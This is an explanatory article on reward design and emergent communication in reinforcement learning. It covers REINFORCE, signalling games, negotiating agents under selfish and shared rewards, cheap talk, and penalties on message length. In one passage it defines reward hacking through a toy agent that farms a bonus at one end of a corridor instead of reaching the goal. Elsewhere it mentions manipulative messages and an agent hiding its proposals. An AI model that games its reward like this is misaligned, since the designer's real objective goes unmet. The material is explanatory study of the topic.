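# Designing rewards for learning agents and inferring them by inverse reinforcement learning

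## What a reward function is and how agents learn to send messages

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. At each step the agent observes a situation, called the state, and takes an action. The state then changes, and a rule called the reward function assigns a number to what just happened. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's weights, the many numbers that determine what it computes. The designer writes the reward function, but training produces the policy, so a designer who wants different behaviour will often start by changing the reward.

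The agent learns to maximise the return, the sum of rewards over time. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor, gamma, between 0 and 1. With gamma at 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 after one step and 0.81 after two.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works this through on a corridor of three cells, L, M and R. The agent can step left or right. A step succeeds with probability 0.8, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. Entering R pays 1 and ends the walk; nothing else pays anything. Write V(M) for the return the agent can expect if it stands at M and heads right. With probability 0.8 it collects 1. With probability 0.2 it is still at M one step later, facing the same prospect at a discount. So

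V(M) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V(M)

which gives V(M) = 0.8 / 0.82, or about 0.976. From L the agent has to reach M first, so V(L) = 0.8 × 0.9 × V(M) + 0.2 × 0.9 × V(L), which comes to about 0.857. The best policy is to go right everywhere.

If the corridor stays the same but the reward function adds 0.2 for every step that ends in L, the best policy changes. An agent at L that keeps pushing left against the wall stays there and collects 0.2 + 0.18 + 0.162 + ... = 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2. That is more than the trip to R is worth, because the agent can collect the bonus for ever but the prize, though five times as large, only once. The best policy is therefore to stay at L for good. Even an agent already at M should turn round, since going back to L is worth about 1.95 and going on to R is still worth 0.976.

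### How rewarded actions become more likely

Those sums used the figure of 0.8, which a learning agent normally doesn't have. It has to try actions and see what they pay. Policy-gradient methods turn that experience directly into changes in the policy, and the classic one is REINFORCE, from Williams (1992), *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. One round goes like this:

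1. The policy gives each available action a probability, and the agent draws one action at random.
2. A reward r arrives.
3. The algorithm subtracts a baseline b from r. The baseline can be zero, or a running average of past rewards.
4. The algorithm changes each weight by α × (r − b) × e. Here α is a small learning rate, and e measures how fast the logarithm of the chosen action's probability rises as that weight rises.

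If the reward beat the baseline, the action just taken becomes more likely. If it fell short, the action becomes less likely. (The name is an acronym for the formula in step 4: "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility".)

The simplest case has two actions, 1 and 0, and a single adjustable number p, the probability of choosing action 1. With a suitable choice of learning rate, the update to p is α × (r − b) × (y − p), where y is the action the agent took. Suppose action 1 earns a reward of 1 and action 0 earns 0.4, with p at 0.5 and α at 0.1, and start with no baseline (b = 0). If the agent draws action 1, p rises by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If it draws action 0, p falls by 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.02, which is the wrong direction. This happens because the worse action still earned a positive reward, so the algorithm reinforced it. But the better action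 changes p more, and each action is drawn half the time, so p rises by 0.015 on average in this round.

Williams proved that this holds in general. The average update never points away from the direction in which expected reward increases fastest, and if every weight has the same constant learning rate, it points exactly in that direction. The baseline doesn't change the average update. If b is 0.7, the average reward at p = 0.5, then action 1 raises p by 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.015. Action 0 now also raises p by 0.015, because its reward is below the baseline and the update therefore makes action 0 less likely. The average change in p is the same as before, but neither action now moves p in the wrong direction. Williams had no theorem showing which baseline is best, only the general belief that comparing each reward with past ones works better.

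The same rule also works when the reward comes only at the end of an episode. The algorithm applies that one number to every choice the agent made in the episode, good or bad, which can include the messages it sent. It therefore needs many episodes to distinguish the choices that mattered from those that didn't.

### Two agents and two symbols

The standard model of how messages get their meaning is the signalling game, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969. A speaker sees an item, either A or B with equal probability, and sends one of two symbols, X or Y. A listener sees only the symbol and has to name the item. Both earn 1 if the answer is right and nothing if it is wrong. Garrido-Merchán calculates that a listener with no channel can only guess and earns 0.5 on average, while a pair with an agreed code earns 1. However, X and Y mean nothing at the start, and the agents have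 no other channel in which to agree on a code.

*Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) uses urns and coloured balls to describe a learning rule even simpler than REINFORCE. The speaker has an urn for each item, which starts with one X ball and one Y ball. The listener has an urn for each symbol, which starts with one A ball and one B ball. Each agent draws a ball from the relevant urn, acts on it and puts it back. Each then adds another ball of the kind it drew to that urn if they succeeded, and leaves the urn unchanged if they failed.

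Suppose the first item is A, the speaker happens to draw X, and the listener happens to answer A. The speaker's A urn now holds two X balls and one Y, and the listener's X urn holds two A balls and one B. The next time A comes up, the pair succeeds with probability 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2, about 0.61, up from 0.5. This round also makes Y more likely to come to mean B, even though the speaker's B urn hasn't changed. The listener now answers B to X only a third of the time, but still answers B to Y half the time, so the next success with B is more likely to come through Y (the odds are 3 to 2). A success through Y would add a Y ball to the speaker's B urn and a B ball to the listener's Y urn.

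Overall the pair has barely improved at this point, from 0.5 to about 0.51, but the gains compound. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) cites a 2009 proof by Argiento and colleagues that, with two equally likely items and two symbols, this kind of learning ends in a perfect code. Early luck determines whether that code is "X for A, Y for B" or the reverse. Both are equally good, so two separate training runs can easily produce incompatible languages.

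With more items, this guarantee no longer holds. Hu and colleagues proved that learning can settle, with positive probability, on codes that waste symbols. With three items and three symbols, for example, the agents can end up using X and Y as synonyms for the first item and Z for both of the others. The listener is then right only two times in three, because the agents never use the spare symbol to tell the other two items apart.

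### Why a bad code can last

A code persists when it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. Suppose two agents use X for A and Y for B. If the speaker swaps the symbols while the listener still reads them the old way, every round fails and both agents' rewards drop from 1 to 0.

An equilibrium under this definition need not be a good outcome. The signalling game also has one in which the speaker sends symbols at random, the listener ignores them, and both earn 0.5. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, because informative symbols don't help if the listener ignores them, and random symbols give the listener nothing to use. Garrido-Merchán points out that a training run which ends with an unused channel has therefore converged, but to the wrong equilibrium, and that a better optimiser won't fix it. The risk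 depends on the game. The urn learners above escape this equilibrium when the two items are equally likely. But Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, reports that when one item is much more common than the other, evolving populations can get stuck with listeners that always name the common one.

When the agents' rewards differ, an equilibrium can be bad for everyone. In the prisoner's dilemma each of two agents either cooperates or defects. Each cell gives the first agent's reward and then the second's:

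| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **First cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second agent cooperates, the first gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If the second defects, the first gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. The first agent does better by defecting in both cases, and so does the second, so the only Nash equilibrium is the bottom right cell, where both defect. Each gets 1 there, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

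Changing the rewards can change the equilibrium. If each agent instead receives the sum of the two numbers in the cell, mutual cooperation gives each agent 6, while a lone defector gets 5. Mutual defection gives each agent 2, and an agent that switches to cooperating gets 5. Cooperation is now better whatever the other agent does, even though the available actions and their consequences are the same as before. Rewards also affect communication, since agents with opposed interests may have little reason to tell each other the truth when sending a message doesn't reduce their reward.

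### What the reward leaves open

In the signalling game, the reward depends only on whether the listener names the right item, so the agents would receive the same reward if they both swapped the meanings of their messages. A message keeps its meaning because the rounds in which the agents used it that way tended to succeed. The designer therefore has only indirect control over the agents' protocol, their shared use of messages. Changing what counts as success will change the protocol, but in ways the designer didn't specify and may not be able to interpret.

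The same holds when neural networks replace the urns. Rita, Michel and colleagues (2024), in *Language Evolution with Deep Learning*, note that no explicit rules define the resulting language; it exists only in the weights of the speaker's network. Some experiments give the listener more help by training it on the correct answers. *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication* (2025) compares an earlier version of the game that does this with one in which both agents learn only whether the round succeeded. Even in the earlier version, the training does not specify which message the speaker should have sent.

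Early work with photographs showed how far the messages agents learn to send can be from what people would call a language. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) reviews a 2017 experiment in which the speaker saw two pictures, such as a dog and a car, drawn from about 500 categories, with one marked as the target. The speaker sent a single symbol, and both agents earned a reward if the listener pointed to the right picture. They became good at it, which suggested that they had invented words for things like dogs and cars. But in 2018 Bouchacourt and Baroni trained agents on the same kind of pictures, then tested them on blobs of random noise, and the agents did nearly as well. So the symbols didn't stand for things like dogs, and more likely carried comparisons of shallow visual properties such as brightness. Two symbols might be enough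 for such comparisons, and the reward function didn't require more.

Hidden structure can be missing in the same way. Freeborn discusses a game with four outfits (a red dress, a blue dress, a red suit and a blue suit) and two speakers, one of whom ends up signalling the garment and the other the colour. The standard listener learns each pair of signals as an indivisible whole, even though the pairs resemble a small grammar, so if it loses the colour signal it can no longer use the garment signal. Freeborn's remedy is to keep the reward and change the listener so that it learns from each part separately. Designers can also restrict the symbols. *Emergent Natural Language with Communication Games for Improving Image Captioning Capabilities* (2025) requires the speaker to use the vocabulary of a natural language, though the reward is still 1 for the right image and 0 otherwise.

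### From reward to behaviour and back

The true objective is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. The proxy reward is the reward function actually written to stand in for it. Reward hacking is earning a high proxy reward through behaviour that fails the true objective. The agent that sits at L in the corridor is reward hacking if the designer wanted it to reach R. Whether the agents in the picture game are reward hacking also depends on the objective. The game worked as a test of whether two networks can coordinate at all, but if the designer hoped for words that a person could learn, the agents earned full reward without producing any.

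A designer writes a reward function, trains agents on it, and finds out what they do and what they say to each other. Inverse reinforcement learning works in the other direction, starting with a record of what a person or program did and looking for a reward function that would explain it. One reason this is hard is that different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. In the corridor, for example, always walking right is optimal for a reward function that gives 1 at R and nothing elsewhere, and also for one that adds 0.05 for each step that ends in L. An observer who only watches the agent walk can't tell which of the two it has.

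## Two negotiating agents under a selfish and a shared reward

In the prisoner's dilemma, giving each agent the sum of both rewards made cooperation the better choice. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) made the same change in a harder problem, where two agents must divide a pool of items and can message each other as they negotiate. The agents were small neural networks that started with no language.

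### The game and its two channels

The pool holds between 0 and 5 each of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent has its own value for one unit of each item, from 0 to 10, and can't see the other's values. The pool and the values change with every game.

The agents take turns, starting with agent A. On its turn an agent either accepts the other's latest proposal, which ends the game, or makes a new one. A proposal lists how many of each item the proposer wants to keep, and the other agent gets the rest. Both agents earn nothing if one accepts a proposal for more than the pool contains, or if they run out of turns.

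With a fixed limit of ten turns, A can stall until turn nine and then make a lopsided offer, leaving B to accept it or get nothing. Cao and colleagues therefore drew the limit at random, between 4 and 10 turns, in their main experiments.

The agents could communicate through two channels. The proposal channel let each agent see the other's proposals, which were binding because the other agent could accept them. The symbol channel carried strings of up to six symbols from a set of eleven. The symbols had no meaning at the start, didn't commit the sender to anything, and couldn't be checked against the sender's private values. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk. The researchers tested each channel alone, both together, and neither. When the proposal channel was closed, the agents still made proposals but couldn't see each other's, so an agent that accepted was agreeing to an unknown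 division.

The agents learned by REINFORCE, with a running average of past rewards as the baseline. Agent A's reward was

R = α R_A + β R_B

where R_A is the value to A of the items A ends up with, and R_B is the value to B of B's items. A selfish agent has α = 1 and β = 0. An agent with a shared reward, which the paper calls prosocial, has α = β = 1. (For agent B, swap the two letters.)

### One negotiation in numbers

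The paper shows a negotiation between two selfish agents that could see each other's proposals. The pool was five peppers, five cherries and one strawberry. Agent A valued them at 8, 7 and 1 per unit, and agent B at 8, 3 and 2. The table adds what each proposal would have been worth.

| Turn | Proposer | Proposer keeps (peppers, cherries, strawberries) | Worth to A | Worth to B | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
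| 1 | A | 3, 4, 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | B | 4, 2, 0 | 30 | 38 | 68 |
| 3 | A | 3, 4, 0 | 52 | 21 | 73 |
| 4 | B | 4, 1, 0 | 37 | 35 | 72 |

A's opening proposal is invalid because A asks for four strawberries and there is only one. Between turns 2 and 4, B gives up a cherry, which is worth 3 to B and 7 to A. If A accepts the last proposal, A gets one pepper, four cherries and the strawberry, worth 8 + 28 + 1 = 37. B gets 32 + 3 = 35, which brings their combined total to 72.

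The best possible total is 77, with all the cherries going to A, the strawberry to B, and the peppers to either. To get there from turn 4, B would have to swap its last cherry for the strawberry. That would raise A's share from 37 to 43 but lower B's from 35 to 34, so a selfish B has no reason to offer the swap. With a shared reward, the same swap raises B's reward from 72 to 77.

### What each reward produced

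Cao and colleagues scored each pair by its total as a fraction of the best possible total, so the deal above would score 72/77, or 0.94. These are averages over 20 training runs, with the random turn limit:

| | Selfish reward | Shared reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No channel | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Symbols only | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Both channels | 0.87 | 0.92 |

Selfish agents scored higher only when they could see proposals. With the proposal channel alone, the middle half of their games scored between 0.81 and 0.95, about the same as with both channels. Symbols alone made no detectable difference, since they scored 0.75 with symbols and 0.77 without communication, with a standard deviation of 0.22 in both cases.

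With no communication channel, switching from the selfish to the shared reward raises the score from 0.77 to 0.95. Adding symbols raises it by another 0.04, to 0.99. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't depend on language, although the paper presents the 0.99 as evidence that cooperation is necessary for language to emerge.

Some arithmetic shows how agents can do so well in silence. An agent's value for an item averages 5, and the higher of the two agents' values averages about 6.8. If one agent simply takes the whole pool, the pair should get about 5/6.8, or 73%, of the best total. That is close to what the selfish agents scored, and those with only symbols did take turns, at random, at taking everything. If one agent instead keeps only the items it values above 5 and leaves the rest to the other, the average value per item rises to about 6.4, or 93% of the best. The agent needs no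 information about its partner to follow this rule, but it has a reason to do so only if the reward is shared. Whatever rule the silent pairs with a shared reward learned, their games lasted 2.3 turns on average, barely more than the two needed for one agent to propose and the other to accept.

Messages then matter mainly when the two agents value an item almost equally. In another printed game, with a shared reward and only symbols, the pool held four peppers, five cherries and one strawberry. A valued them at 1, 7 and 9, and B at 7, 0 and 10. A first proposed to keep the cherries and the strawberry, for a total of 72. After a message from B, A gave up the strawberry in its next proposal, raising the total to the maximum of 73. Without a message, A couldn't have known that B valued the strawberry at 10 rather than, say, 8. Gains like this one are small, but they closed most of the gap between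 0.95 and the maximum score, and the scores became much more consistent (the standard deviation fell from 0.11 to 0.02).

Agents with a shared reward did worse with both channels open (0.92) than with symbols alone, even though they could have ignored the proposals and done exactly what the symbols-only pairs did. Cao and colleagues suspect an optimisation problem, in which training settles on using proposals because they have a meaning from the start, and never reaches the better symbol code.

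In the version with a fixed limit of ten turns, agents with a shared reward scored 0.85 with no channel and 0.95 with symbols, a larger gain than in the main experiment. Selfish agents scored only 0.23 with no channel but 0.74 with symbols. Even if every item went to the agent that valued it less, the total reward should average nearly half of the best possible, so many of the selfish agents' games with no channel must have ended without a valid deal. Symbols evidently helped selfish agents reach deals, perhaps only by helping them settle when to accept. The paper doesn't explain this improvement, which fits poorly with the conclusion that selfish agents can't use the symbol channel.

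### What the messages carried

The agents with a shared reward took on different roles, although the game gave them the same abilities. A's messages carried no information, while B used a variety of symbols. Cao and colleagues infer that B was reporting its values and that A compared them with its own to find the best division.

They tested this with a probe, a separate network that predicts the hidden values from the messages and the pool. For agents with a shared reward, the probe predicted B's values correctly 81% of the time and A's 26%. For selfish agents, it was correct 25% of the time for B and 21% for A. A probe with blank inputs scored 20%, so the selfish agents' messages carried almost no information about their values. Most of those messages repeated one symbol, whatever the items were.

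A probe like this can show that a message contains information, but not that any agent uses it. Lazaridou and Baroni distinguish positive signalling, where messages depend on what the sender knows, from positive listening, where messages change what the receiver does. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) reports signalling without listening, in agents whose messages gave information about their own next action but had no effect on the other agent. Worse performance without the channel doesn't prove that agents communicate either, because the extra network capacity that comes with a channel can help them learn even if they don't communicate.

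There is some evidence that the negotiating agents respond to each other's messages. The probe predicted the accepted division with 80% accuracy from the messages and the pool, and with 57% from the pool alone. A's change of mind about the strawberry also suggests this. A more direct test would be to replace B's message mid-game and see whether A's next proposal changes.

### A selfish agent among generous partners

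In those experiments, both agents always had the same kind of reward. Cao and colleagues also trained one agent against a community of ten agents, either one or five of which had a shared reward and the rest a selfish one. They then tested it only against the partners with a shared reward.

With the symbol channel, selfish agents collected 97% to 100% of what the entire pool was worth to them. With only proposals, they collected 76% to 88%, or at least 95% when each partner carried a name tag, which let the selfish agent learn which partners were generous.

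The first pool above shows why a generous partner accepts this. If A takes everything, A gets 76 and B gets nothing, but B's shared reward is also 76, out of a possible 77. If B is selfish and takes everything, the total is 57, which A, with the shared reward, still prefers to no deal. The shared reward gives an agent nothing extra for getting a fair portion. A designer who controls both agents may not care, since only the total matters, but if the designer controls only the agent with the shared reward, others can exploit it.

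The agents turned the symbols into a working language in only one of the community settings, where an agent with a shared reward faced five partners with a shared reward and no name tags. The pairs scored 0.98. The partners used the symbols in largely unrelated ways, even though they all talked to the same agent. When the partners had name tags, no language appeared. The researchers suspect that the agents could already tell from the tags who was cooperative, and so had less use for the messages.

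### How much conflict talk can survive

Cao and colleagues relate the selfish agents' failure to the theory of cheap talk in Sobel and Crawford's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In that theory, a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, and sends a message. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both.

Garrido-Merchán gives the standard version with numbers. The sender sees a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The receiver wants its action to match that number, and the sender wants the action to be higher than the number by a fixed amount b, called the bias. Each agent's loss is the square of the distance between the action and the one it wanted.

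With any bias b, exact reports can't last. For example, if b were 0.1 and the receiver took every report at face value, a sender that saw 0.5 would report 0.6, and the receiver would do better to stop believing it.

A vaguer report can still hold in equilibrium. Suppose the sender says "low" when the number is below 0.3 and "high" otherwise. The receiver's best response is to pick the middle of the range, 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". A sender that sees exactly 0.3 would like an action of 0.4, which is halfway between those two, so it is indifferent between the words. Below 0.3 it prefers the result of "low", and above 0.3 the result of "high". Neither agent gains by changing its strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium in which the sender's report is truthful but imprecise.

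All equilibria of this game work this way, by dividing the range into intervals and reporting only which one the number falls in. The number of intervals N has to satisfy

2bN(N − 1) < 1

A bias of 0.05 allows up to three intervals and a bias of 0.1 allows two. From 0.25 upwards only one is left, so the message conveys nothing. Game theorists call this babbling. Sobel and Crawford proved under more general assumptions that equilibria have this interval form. Under some further assumptions they showed that the receiver does better, in the equilibrium with the most intervals, as the two sides' preferences become more similar. (The original proof contained errors. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, repaired it and confirmed that the theorem is correct.)

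Communication gets coarser as the conflict of interest grows, and in this example it disappears only at a threshold. Cao and colleagues therefore overstate the theory when they summarise it as finding that once interests "diverge by a finite amount, no communication is to be expected". A bias of 0.1 is finite and still allows two distinct messages. Crawford (2017) is more cautious in *Modeling Strategic Communication*, writing that the receiver ignores cheap talk in equilibrium when preferences are opposed, but that talk may or may not have an influence when they are partly aligned. Lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* add that some alignment exists more often than one might think.

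The agents' interests also partly align in the negotiation game. In the first pool, if A gives B one pepper for two cherries, A gains 14 − 8 = 6 and B gains 8 − 6 = 2, so both could benefit if A conveyed that it would accept such a trade. But a selfish agent also gains from having more of everything, so it has a reason to exaggerate. The 1982 model has only one sender, one number and one action, so it doesn't show how these incentives balance over several turns and three items. And since babbling is an equilibrium in every cheap-talk game, the selfish agents' useless messages are consistent with the theory even if a better equilibrium was available. Cao and colleagues thought that one-off games might be part of the problem. If the same agents met repeatedly and remembered earlier games, they could punish one that had lied.

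Garrido-Merchán argues that a wider channel won't let agents with conflicting rewards communicate more precisely, because the conflict limits how precise a stable protocol can be. The remedies are to bring the rewards closer together, to penalize sending messages, or to let one side commit in advance to how it will report.

### Communication between partial rivals

Noukhovitch and colleagues challenged the pessimistic reading in *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021). They built a game that let them increase conflict gradually. The sender and the receiver each have a target on a circle, and the angle between the targets is the bias. Their interests range from identical at 0° to opposed at 180°. The sender sends a message, and the receiver picks a point on the circle.

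Suppose each agent loses the distance in degrees from the point the receiver picks to its own target. A receiver with no information picks at random, and both agents lose 90 on average. If the sender reveals its target, the receiver can work out its own and pick it, so the receiver loses nothing and the sender's loss equals the bias. Both are better off than if the sender had said nothing when the bias is 60°, but the sender is worse off when it is 120°.

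Agents trained with standard methods behaved roughly as this suggests. They communicated in proportion to how closely their interests aligned, and communication was negligible at biases of 120° or more. So selfish agents can learn to use cheap talk with ordinary reinforcement learning if the conflict between them is mild enough.

Noukhovitch and colleagues also distinguish communication from manipulation. A message can change what the receiver does and leave the receiver worse off. Such a message would still pass a test for positive listening, so in a competitive game one also has to check whether the receiver gained.

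They then returned to the negotiation game. They failed to reproduce the earlier result for the symbol channel, which is a reason to treat that part of the 2018 paper with some caution. They also found that agent A learned to hide its proposals from B. When they changed the rule for how a negotiation ends, selfish agents did communicate, so the original failure was partly due to the rules of the game and not to the selfish reward alone.

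All of these agents had to invent their codes, whereas people and agents built on language models start with words that already have meanings. This may change what cheap talk can do. Crawford describes models in which people first take messages at face value and then reason only a few steps beyond that. In those models, unlike in equilibrium, cheap talk can influence a listener even when the two sides' interests are opposed. An agent that starts out believing what it reads might therefore respond to a rival's messages, which the 2018 agents ignored, and could do worse as a result.

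## A charge for long messages

In the negotiation game, agents can send symbols without penalty. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, studied how agents use symbols when their interests don't conflict, first without a penalty and then with a penalty for each symbol.

The speaker sees one of 1,000 inputs and sends a message of up to 30 symbols, the last of which is always an end marker. The listener reads the message and names the input. The most common input comes up 13% of the time, and the input ranked r comes up 1/r as often, which roughly matches how word frequencies fall off in human languages.

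Both agents are LSTMs, neural networks that process a sequence one symbol at a time and keep a running memory. Training lowers the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the listener assigns to the right input. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and 6.9 when the listener guesses uniformly among 1,000 inputs. The only other term in the training objective is a bonus for varied output, which keeps the speaker exploring.

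### Frequent inputs got the longest messages

People tend to use short words for common things, a pattern known as Zipf's law of abbreviation. An optimal code gives the shortest available messages to the most common inputs. With an alphabet of 40 symbols, including the end marker, there is one message of length 1 (the end marker alone), 39 of length 2 and 1,521 of length 3. The optimal code therefore uses one symbol for the most common input, two for each of the next 39 and three for each of the other 960. These groups account for 13.4%, 43.8% and 42.8% of occurrences, so the average message length is 0.134 × 1 + 0.438 × 2 + 0.428 × 3 = 2.29.

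The agents' messages averaged 29.40 symbols, close to the limit, and the most frequent inputs got the longest messages. Chaabouni and colleagues randomly reassigned the same lengths to the inputs 100,000 times and found that the agents' code was significantly longer than expected by chance. The messages were also long when all inputs were equally common.

To find the cause, the researchers looked at agents before training. An untrained speaker picks symbols at random, so it stops with probability 1/40 at each step and averages about 21 symbols. It doesn't otherwise favor long messages. The researchers then fed several codes to 50 untrained listeners and measured the distances between messages in the listeners' memory. Messages from trained speakers were further apart than random strings, human words or messages in the optimal code. The researchers concluded that listeners can tell long messages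 apart more easily, and that a speaker has no reason to be brief when length isn't penalized.

This evidence is suggestive, but the codes differed in more than length. For example, trained speakers also repeated symbols heavily. Galke and Raviv (2024) add in *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* that longer messages allow more combinations. That can't be the whole reason here, since the 1,561 possible messages of three symbols or fewer are already enough for every input.

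In *LazImpa*, Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux (2020) tested which symbols the listener used by replacing one at a time with a random symbol and checking whether the listener's answer changed. Only about 3.3 symbols per message mattered, all near the end, though the test could miss symbols that duplicate each other. But the agents became accurate only after their messages had grown beyond about 25 symbols. Long messages therefore seem to help agents find a code, even though the agents hardly need the extra length once they have one.

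### Putting a price on each symbol

Chaabouni and colleagues then changed the objective to

loss + α × message length

where α is the price per symbol. The speaker learns by REINFORCE, with minus the loss as its reward, so anything added to the loss comes off the reward. Suppose the speaker tries two messages for the same input, one of 30 symbols and one of 7, and the listener understands both with a loss of 0.1. Without a charge, both earn −0.1 and the speaker has no reason to prefer either. With α at 0.5, they earn −15.1 and −3.6, so training favours the short one. The charge doesn't affect the listener directly, because the length of a message doesn't depend on the listener's weights.

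These are the mean lengths for the 40-symbol alphabet, weighted by how often each input or word occurs:

| Code | Mean length |
| --- | --- |
| Agents, no charge | 29.40 |
| Agents, α = 0.5 | 7.22 |
| English words | 3.68 |
| Optimal code | 2.29 |

With the length penalty, the agents gave their shortest messages to the most common inputs, as people do. They had reason to avoid long messages because, at α = 0.5, a 30-symbol message incurs a penalty of 15, more than twice the 6.9 that the listener would lose by guessing uniformly. A 7-symbol message incurs a penalty of 3.5, so it is worth sending if the listener understands it. That is still far above the optimal code's average penalty of about 1.15.

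### Had silence become the best policy?

The charge also slowed training, and fewer runs succeeded as α rose. When Chaabouni and colleagues used an alphabet of 1,000 symbols, the agents came close to the optimal code at α = 1, but the researchers couldn't train them to communicate at all at higher values. They attribute this to too much pressure to be brief. That could mean that silence had become the best policy, or that communicating was still better but the agents failed to learn how.

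A rough calculation supports the second. A silent speaker sends only the end marker, which carries a penalty of α. The listener can still use what it knows about the frequencies, which lowers its average loss from 6.9 to about 5.2, so the total for silence is α + 5.2. The optimal code for this alphabet averages 1.86 symbols and leaves the listener with no loss, for a total of 1.86α. Silence has the lower total only if α is above about 6.

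A partial code could pay sooner. For example, the speaker could use the one-symbol message for both of the two most common inputs. That would shorten the average message by 0.067 symbols but add 0.128 to the average loss, so it pays only once α reaches about 1.9. Just above α = 1, then, the best policy was still to give every input its own message. (These sums leave out the exploration bonus.)

The likely problem is the order in which the agents learn. With 1,000 symbols to choose from, an untrained speaker almost always reaches the 30-symbol limit. At α = 1 the charge is then about 30, while the gain from perfect understanding would be at most 6.9. Shortening messages reduces the charge immediately, but making them meaningful helps only after the listener has learned to read them. If the speaker falls silent before then, the listener has nothing to learn from, and the speaker would be charged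 for any new symbols even though the listener would ignore them.

That is a Nash equilibrium, like babbling, but it is harder to leave. Any positive charge makes silence strictly better for the speaker as long as the listener ignores its messages, whereas without the charge the speaker may still happen on a useful message. This explanation is an inference, because Chaabouni and colleagues don't describe what the speakers in the failed runs sent.

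### Charging only after success

Rita and colleagues made the charge depend on how well the agents were doing:

α = accuracy⁴⁵ / 10

The high power keeps the charge close to zero until the agents almost always succeed.

| Accuracy | Price per symbol | Cost of 30 symbols |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 90% | 0.0009 | 0.03 |
| 99% | 0.064 | 1.9 |
| 100% | 0.1 | 3 |

The agents can therefore explore long messages first and shorten them later. But this charge alone didn't shorten the messages. The standard listener relied on symbols near the end, so accuracy dropped when the speaker began to cut them, and the charge almost disappeared. A fall in accuracy from 99% to 90% makes the charge about seventy times lower. The fixed charge of 2019 had shortened messages with a standard listener, at least in the runs that succeeded, because it stayed in force when accuracy dropped.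 So the failure is specific to this schedule and doesn't show that a charge on the speaker can never work by itself.

The remedy was to change the listener's objective as well. An "impatient" listener guesses after every symbol, and its loss is the average over those guesses. Suppose the loss is 6.9 for each guess until the listener reads the symbol that identifies the input, and zero from then on. In a 30-symbol message, the average loss is 6.2 if the identifying symbol comes 28th and 0.46 if it comes third. The speaker shares this loss, so it lowers its own loss by putting the information first, and can then drop the rest without harming accuracy.

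With both changes, the frequency-weighted mean length fell to 3.78, compared with 29.91 for standard agents in the same experiments and an average of 3.55 across four human languages. All six training runs reached 99% accuracy. With the impatient listener and without the charge, common inputs got shorter messages, but messages still averaged around 20 symbols.

The agents still added symbols that the listener didn't need. With every input counted equally, messages averaged 5.49 symbols, including the end marker, and only 2.67 of them were informative. Rita and colleagues don't explain this, but the way they average the guesses rewards padding at the end, which may be part of the reason. If the message in the last example stopped at five symbols instead of 30, its average loss would rise from 0.46 to 2.8, because there would be fewer correct guesses to dilute the two wrong ones.

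More generally, if the losses before the listener recognises the input add up to S, a message of n symbols has a total loss of S/n + 0.1n at the full charge. This is lowest when n is the square root of 10S. With S at 3, the best length is about 5.5 symbols, even if the first three are enough to identify the input. Adding up the losses instead of averaging them would remove the incentive to send longer messages than needed.

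### Pricing bits instead of symbols

Counting symbols is a crude way to measure how much a message uses a channel. Kapoor, Bhisikar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Say and How Precisely*, charge for bits instead. Their speaker produces numbers, which the system rounds to whole multiples of a step size before sending. Numbers further from zero take more bits, and zero takes none. For a number z and a step size δ, the charge is a price λ times

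log₂(2|z|/δ + 1)

which is 0 when z is zero, about 1.6 when z is one step from zero, and 3.9 at seven steps. The formula changes smoothly with z, so training can calculate directly how to make a message cheaper. The 2019 speaker had to discover this by trying messages of different lengths.

They tested this on an 8 × 8 grid, where a speaker that can see the goal guides a listener that can't. The goal is in one of six cells, with probabilities from 51.5% down to 0.3%. At λ = 0.004 the listener always reached the goal, and messages averaged 4.75 bits. The speaker used an average of 0.25 bits for the most common goal and 15.98 for the rarest. Kapoor and colleagues attribute the long messages for the rarest goal partly to lack of practice, since it came up in only 52 training episodes, compared with more than 25,000 for the most common.

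They also varied the charge, λ. At λ = 0.00001 the agents used about 110 bits per episode. At 0.0005 the agents used 90 bits and still always succeeded, so some of their earlier messages' content was redundant. At 0.008 the rate fell below 1.81 bits, which the paper gives as the minimum the task needs, and success dropped to about 55%. (According to a caption in the same paper, success was still perfect up to that charge, so the exact point where it drops is uncertain.) A listener that ignored the speaker and always headed for the most common goal would succeed 51.5% of the time, so the messages were helping very little by then.

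The minimum of 1.81 bits is the entropy of the goals, a measure of how uncertain the listener is before it hears anything. It is a strict limit only if the listener has to work out from the bits alone where each message ends. Here the speaker can also send nothing, without penalty, so a code could use no bits for the most common goal, one bit for each of the next two and two bits for each of the other three. That code would average only about 0.58 bits, so a rate below 1.81 bits didn't by itself make failure unavoidable. As in the 2019 experiment, the agents may have missed a short code that would have worked.

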